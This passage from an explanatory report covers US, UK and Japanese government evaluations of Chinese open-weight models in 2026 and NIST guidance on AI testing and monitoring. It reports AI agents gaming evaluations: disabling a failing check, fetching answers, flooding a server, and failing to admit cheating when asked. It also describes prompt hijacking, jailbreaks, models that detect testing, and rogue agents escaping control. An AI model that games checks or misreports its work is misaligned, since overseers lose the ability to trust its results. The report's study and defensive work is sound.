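V4 did better on cost, where it was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks and ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. In 2025 the comparable American model was cheaper. GPT-5.4 mini was the only US model that passed CAISI's filters for similar performance and price per token, so the result again covers a single pair. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failed attempts. Part of V4's advantage probably comes from its price for cached input (text the provider has kept from an earlier request), which was a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's. Agents reread the same text at every step, so the lower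 price makes them much cheaper to run.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out a month after officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing reviews. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on June 16. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025 (a lag of about six months), and its hacking ability, which CAISI estimated with a separate statistical model, was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026 (about four months).

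Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6's 60 percent.

GLM-5.2 was far less capable at hacking than the best American models, even though it lagged them by only four months. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives an agent 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how powerful an attack it can build from each. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available points, and Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent. The difference was so large because American models had improved so much between February and April.

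GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking surprisingly well. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, planted in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that keeps refining attacks against one particular model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. CAISI ran these attacks on HijackEval, a new private benchmark, so the results can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's poor ones from 2025.

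CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the same skills but don't state a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. These results cover only prompting, not retraining the model to remove its refusals.

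CAISI ran the capability tests on American models with their system-level safeguards off, because a filter that blocks a hacking task would make a capable model look incapable. It turned the safeguards back on for the safeguard tests, to see what the public could get from the models. It added no filters to the Chinese models in either set of tests, because people who host those models themselves get none. These choices suit each test's purpose, but they complicate the meaning of the lag. The practical gap for misuse may be much smaller than four months, because a criminal with an ordinary GPT-5.5 account cannot use all the hacking ability CAISI measured in that model, while one who downloads GLM-5.2 can use all of that model's.

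### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 appeared on July 16, 2026. A week later, before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, UK AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reports that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. (CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent earlier that month, so the score seems to vary a little between setups.) K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable American models, which the institutes did not name, achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

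The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded from this that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders, and the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

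K3's position on CAISI's hacking chart is less certain than other models' positions because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, might explain K3's weakness at exploits. That is plausible, but CAISI did not test it in the assessment.

The lead among open-weight models soon changed again. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back its weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the gains to further training of GLM-5.2's base model and reports scores more than double GLM-5.2's on exploitation benchmarks.

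Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI's September 17 assessment called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic, and their own tests showed that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities, similar to Mythos Preview's, to build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits from that contrast, but CAISI had already found that neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 resisted requests to develop exploits.

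Japan's AI Safety Institute reached a similar result on capability. Its evaluation, published on October 30, found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to a Japanese news site (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). This supports Z.ai's claim of a doubling, but it compares two Chinese models and so doesn't give a lag in months.

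The security firm Irregular was more reserved about GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an openly available model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) described some of its success as cheating.

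### What the lag figure depends on

CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, but this is weak evidence that China was catching up. The two models scored nearly the same on the tests CAISI gave both. GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead on CTF-Archive-Diamond, two behind on PortBench, and within about two points on the rest. Yet CAISI matched V4 with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5.

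A change in the tests may explain part of this. Between May and July, CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench. V4 might well have matched a newer American model on the July tests.

CAISI defends its method mainly by saying that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them for their results. This answers the charge of cherry-picking within a report well, and DeepSeek offered no such assurance about its own selection. But the suite as a whole could still favor the skills American companies have worked on hardest, and committing to benchmarks in advance does not make reports with different suites comparable.

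Hartford's objection to private tests in 2025 also applies to PortBench, since nobody outside CAISI can check that it set up the Chinese models as carefully as the American ones. Setup can change the results. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, a bigger difference than any between the models in the table on those tests. CAISI used the better prompt in its evaluation and, as with V4, reproduced some of the developer's own scores. The American lead is just as clear on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which are public, so it does not rest on private tests alone.

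The choice of American models also affects the comparison. CAISI's May chart compared the most capable "publicly released" models, so it excluded Mythos Preview, which was then available only to selected organizations. The July report included it. Including Mythos doesn't change the match between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, but because Mythos is so strong, it steepens the American trend line and widens the apparent lead at the top.

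Finally, token limits don't account for differences in price between models. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus. A comparison at equal cost would show a smaller lag on tasks the cheaper model sometimes completes, though extra attempts would not help on tasks it can never do.

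### Other estimates

UK AISI estimated, from its own tests, a lag in hacking of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, as it did in CAISI's assessment. On the long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on those attacks, so its lag there was more than seven months, outside UK AISI's headline range. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

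The research group Epoch AI has estimated a shorter lag in general capability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025. Epoch compares open with closed models, while CAISI compares Chinese with American ones, but the two gaps overlap heavily because most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese.

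The lag in Epoch's data also depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 in the table published by Epoch AI (2026), just above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and just below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind if measured from GPT-5, which it had passed, and five months behind if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not yet reached.

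| Estimate by | Models | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | overall | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | leading open-weight models | overall | 4 on average |

All of these estimates put the best Chinese models less than a year behind. The House Homeland Security Committee's description of their performance as "near-frontier", in a joint report of November 2026 on Chinese AI (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)), fits every estimate. The committee was explaining why American companies adopt these models, and a lag of six months may hardly matter to a business that wants a cheap coding assistant.

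The estimates of GLM-5.3's lag are harder to reconcile. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability, level with the American frontier of early 2026. Anthropic's researchers suggest a shorter lag by comparing it with Mythos Preview, which was announced in April. Both could be right, because Anthropic concentrated on exploits, where Z.ai reports GLM-5.3's largest gains. Companies preparing for attackers who use downloadable models would do better to plan for the shorter lag, since attackers will use a model for whatever it does best.

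## Guidance on how to test and monitor AI systems

A published lag of six or eight months depends on many smaller decisions, such as which prompt a tester uses and how they calculate the margin of error. The center also writes guidance on these decisions for other people who test AI systems. NIST's guidance is voluntary. NIST usually publishes a draft, invites public comments and revises it before issuing a final version. Reports that only present research have no comment period.

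| Document | Subject | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | managing misuse risk | January 2025 | second draft |
| Research blog post | cheating in agent evaluations | December 2025 | finished |
| NIST AI 800-2 | automated benchmark evaluations | January 30, 2026 | first draft, comments closed |
| NIST AI 800-3 | statistics for evaluations | February 19, 2026 | finished |
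| NIST AI 800-4 | monitoring deployed systems | March 2026 | finished |
| Key practices | incidents in training and evaluation | October 16, 2026 | version 1.0 |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | measuring uplift | November 24, 2026 | first draft, comments open until February 22, 2027 |

Neither 800-1 nor 800-2 appears in a final version on NIST's list of the center's updates.

### Misuse risk

AISI released the second draft of 800-1, on the misuse of foundation models, shortly before President Trump took office. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and misuse means deliberately using one to cause harm, for example to plan a cyberattack. Under the draft, developers should estimate the risk of misuse before releasing a model, guard its weights against theft, and look for misuse after release. The comment period ran until March 15, 2025, according to NIST's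 *Guidelines* (2024).

Work on 800-1 then seems to have stalled. A NIST presentation in March 2026 covered 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not 800-1. The most likely reason is a change of mission. In July 2025 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that NIST should turn from risk evaluations to standards and measurement, MeriTalk reported. The 800-1 draft is about how developers should reduce a risk, whereas the center's next publications were about how to measure a model.

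### Cheating in agent evaluations

An agent can pass a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. A model can therefore cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that it is doing anything wrong. This is a sensible definition for measurement because the score is misleading either way.

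NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* distinguishes between solution contamination, in which an AI agent finds the answer somewhere, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task, and gives examples of both. OpenAI's o3 was supposed to fix a bug in a software library, but downloaded a newer version of the library to read the fix. When a check in a program failed, OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding.

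CAISI had far too many transcripts (logs of everything an agent did in a test) for its staff to read, so it used AI models to review them. According to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer received a transcript, the intended solution, the original score and a list of known tricks. It rated from 1 to 10 its confidence that the agent had cheated. CAISI averaged the ratings of several reviewers and counted cases with an average of 5 or more. People checked every reported case in which cheating had succeeded.

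Models solved tasks by cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs for Cybench and 4.8 percent of those for CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, they did so by looking up newer code in 0.1 percent of logs and by gaming the grader in 0.2 percent. These figures are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. The CVE-Bench rate is high partly because a few of its 15 tasks had loopholes that several models found. One of those models was Anthropic's Opus 4, which had the top CVE-Bench score in the center's 2025 comparison, so loopholes may have raised that score a little.

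Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried at least once to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench challenge, and none guessed correctly. CyberScoop reported that UK AISI later found attempted cheating in all the newer models it tested for it, including GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, which strengthens the case for reading transcripts.

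The post also exposed faults in CAISI's tests. CAISI had never told models that they were not allowed to look up Cybench answers online. It had also run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the fixes. Coding tests now run offline, and agents in hacking tests can install software but can visit only approved websites. The new CVE-Bench prompt includes a warning that crashing the server by other means counts as failure.

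CAISI advises other evaluators to do much the same: review transcripts with AI help, close loopholes, state the rules in the prompt and enforce them. It also wants benchmark designers to specify what agents may use, so that different laboratories run a benchmark under the same rules. CAISI later contributed these lessons to a joint paper with UK AISI and other evaluators, according to NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

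### Benchmark evaluations

NIST's draft of 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, includes several of the same lessons and covers tests that a computer can run and score. It is written mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at outside evaluators. Its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

CAISI wants evaluators to first write down what ability they are measuring and how they will use the result, as Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. They should then record whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy, as a multiple-choice biology exam is for laboratory skill. They should report results with error bars and limit their claims to what the benchmark covers. CAISI also warns that benchmarks suit structured tasks with checkable answers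 but are less useful for subjective tasks or work that people and models do together.

Some of the draft's principles can conflict. Evaluators should treat models alike so that scores are comparable, but they may need to adjust the setup to get a model's best performance. CAISI met this problem with GLM-5.2, whose mathematics scores depended on the prompt. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers a reasonable compromise in which answers are always scored the same way, but prompts can differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do.

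That document is also the clearest evidence that anyone uses the draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It published its guide in July 2026, describes it as building most notably on 800-2, and takes the guide's design principles from the draft. The center belongs to the network, so this is not quite independent approval. Still, evaluators in other countries will get the center's methods through the guide even if NIST never finishes the draft.

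CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments it received on 800-2, so the public comments come from groups that released their own. A coalition of civil rights and civil society organizations praised the framework in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and hoped to see it strengthened and expanded.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University called the draft's structure well designed but objected that the draft concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. If an agent succeeds 70 percent of the time and always fails the same tasks, a company can give those tasks to people, but if it fails unpredictably, the company cannot safely leave any task to it. A single run cannot distinguish the two cases, so the researchers want evaluators to repeat every task and vary the wording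 of the instructions. They had tested 14 frontier models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily.

This is a good objection, and NIST could address it without restructuring the draft. The draft already mentions repeated trials, but mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

CAISI's own evaluations in 2026 follow much of the draft, including its advice on error bars and cost limits. They follow the advice on comparability less closely, because CAISI changed benchmarks between May and July. CAISI could also apply its own advice on transcripts to PortBench, its private programming test, by sharing transcripts for a sample of the tasks. Outsiders could then check the setup while the other tasks stayed secret.

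The 2025 announcement on DeepSeek came out four months before the draft. Its sweeping heading on cost would have broken the rule about limited claims.

### What an error bar covers

The statistical report, 800-3, addresses whether a score describes accuracy on the test's own questions or on all questions like them, which many evaluators leave unclear. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The same number may be the best estimate of both, but its uncertainty is different for each.

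Imagine a benchmark of 100 questions. A model always answers 60 of them correctly and gets each of the other 40 right half the time, so its average is 80 percent. Its score varies from run to run because of the 40 uncertain questions. If each question is run k times, the variance of the average is

benchmark accuracy: W / (100k)

generalized accuracy: B / 100 + W / (100k)

W is the average variance in the model's answers to the same question. Here it is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, because a fifty-fifty question has a variance of 0.25 and the others have none. B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, which is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. The margins of error at 95 percent confidence are as follows.

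| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 ± 6.2 | 80 ± 7.8 |
| 10 | 80 ± 2.0 | 80 ± 5.2 |
| unlimited | 80 ± 0 | 80 ± 4.8 |

With enough runs, the evaluator knows exactly how well the model does on these 100 questions, but not whether the questions happen to be easy. Only more questions will reduce that uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that one is better at the subject in general. Most people who read a score want to know about the subject, so they need the wider error bar that accounts for the choice of questions.

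NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a statistical technique similar to the IRT-based method behind the lag estimates. It applied the technique to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The technique gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

The technique can also separate B, the variation between questions, from W, the variation between repeated attempts at the same question, which is much of what the Princeton researchers were asking for. In NIST's example, a set of models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their success varied more from one question to another, a difference the averages alone don't show.

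### Monitoring and incidents

Tests before release take place in controlled conditions, but people use models in ways that testers did not foresee, and some models can detect that they are being tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how organizations monitor systems already in use. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

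They sort monitoring into six kinds, according to what the monitor checks:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure provides steady service
- whether its dealings with people are transparent and of high quality
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with laws and standards
- whether its wider effects are good for people

The report mostly lists problems and makes few recommendations. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards and often did not know what to measure. Detailed logs help to explain failures but can expose users' private information. Existing databases of AI incidents use different criteria, which makes it hard to learn from other people's failures. One participant said it was unclear what to do after a monitor finds an anomaly. The center also had trouble keeping its own experts. Four of the report's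 eight authors had left NIST before it came out.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), which the center wrote with the NSA and CISA, partly answers the question about anomalies. It is for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It attributes the need for these practices to the agents' autonomy and advanced hacking abilities. NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents that May, with more than 400 participants.

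The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security. Agent hijacking does not count, because an attacker has given the instruction. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses the plainer term "rogue".

The ten practices cover five stages. Organizations should prepare by building technical controls and training staff, and should monitor agents for unexpected activity. They should also test and protect the monitors themselves, which is wise when agents are good at hacking. If an incident happens, they should preserve evidence and shut the activity down, then verify that containment works before restarting the agent. Finally, they should coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information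 with the public.

The practices deal with AI systems escaping human control, a risk that the center's 2025 mandate had seemed to set aside. Like 800-1, they give advice on managing a danger as well as measuring it.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordination with affected parties but are voluntary, so an outside organization whose systems an agent has damaged still depends on the operator choosing to tell it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November 2 bulletin, lists responsibilities and information sharing among the subjects for future work. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents.

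### Uplift

Uplift is how much a model improves what people can do. A benchmark can show that a model has extensive knowledge of biology without showing whether a beginner could use that knowledge to make something dangerous. Similarly, a capable model may not make its users much more productive. The center opened its draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, for comment with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

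The standard way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign some participants to work with the model and others to work with what they would otherwise have, such as internet search. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. In a cheaper design, each participant does one task with the model and another without it, but practice on the first task may affect their results on the second.

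Such trials need many participants. Suppose 45 of 100 participants succeed with the model and 30 of 100 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95 percent margin of error is about 13 points, so the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 points. A small trial that finds no uplift is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. The choice of participants also matters, because a model that helps beginners a lot may help experts only a little.

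### Agent standards and the two agreements

The center's other projects have produced less so far. In early 2026 the center launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote secure agents that can work with one another's systems. A request for information on agent security drew about 400 replies, and the center held a workshop on classifying the tools agents use. In March it said it would publish guidelines on agent security and on preventing distillation. Neither set had appeared on its list of updates by early December.

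The center has agreed to help evaluate models for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies use generative AI, under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. It also has an agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined to work on testing AI systems without revealing confidential data. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets researchers analyze data that they cannot see or copy, according to Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. The center has announced both agreements, but its list of updates shows no results from either. If the OpenMined work succeeds, outsiders could rerun private benchmarks like PortBench without learning the questions, which could help with a standing complaint about the center's use of such benchmarks.
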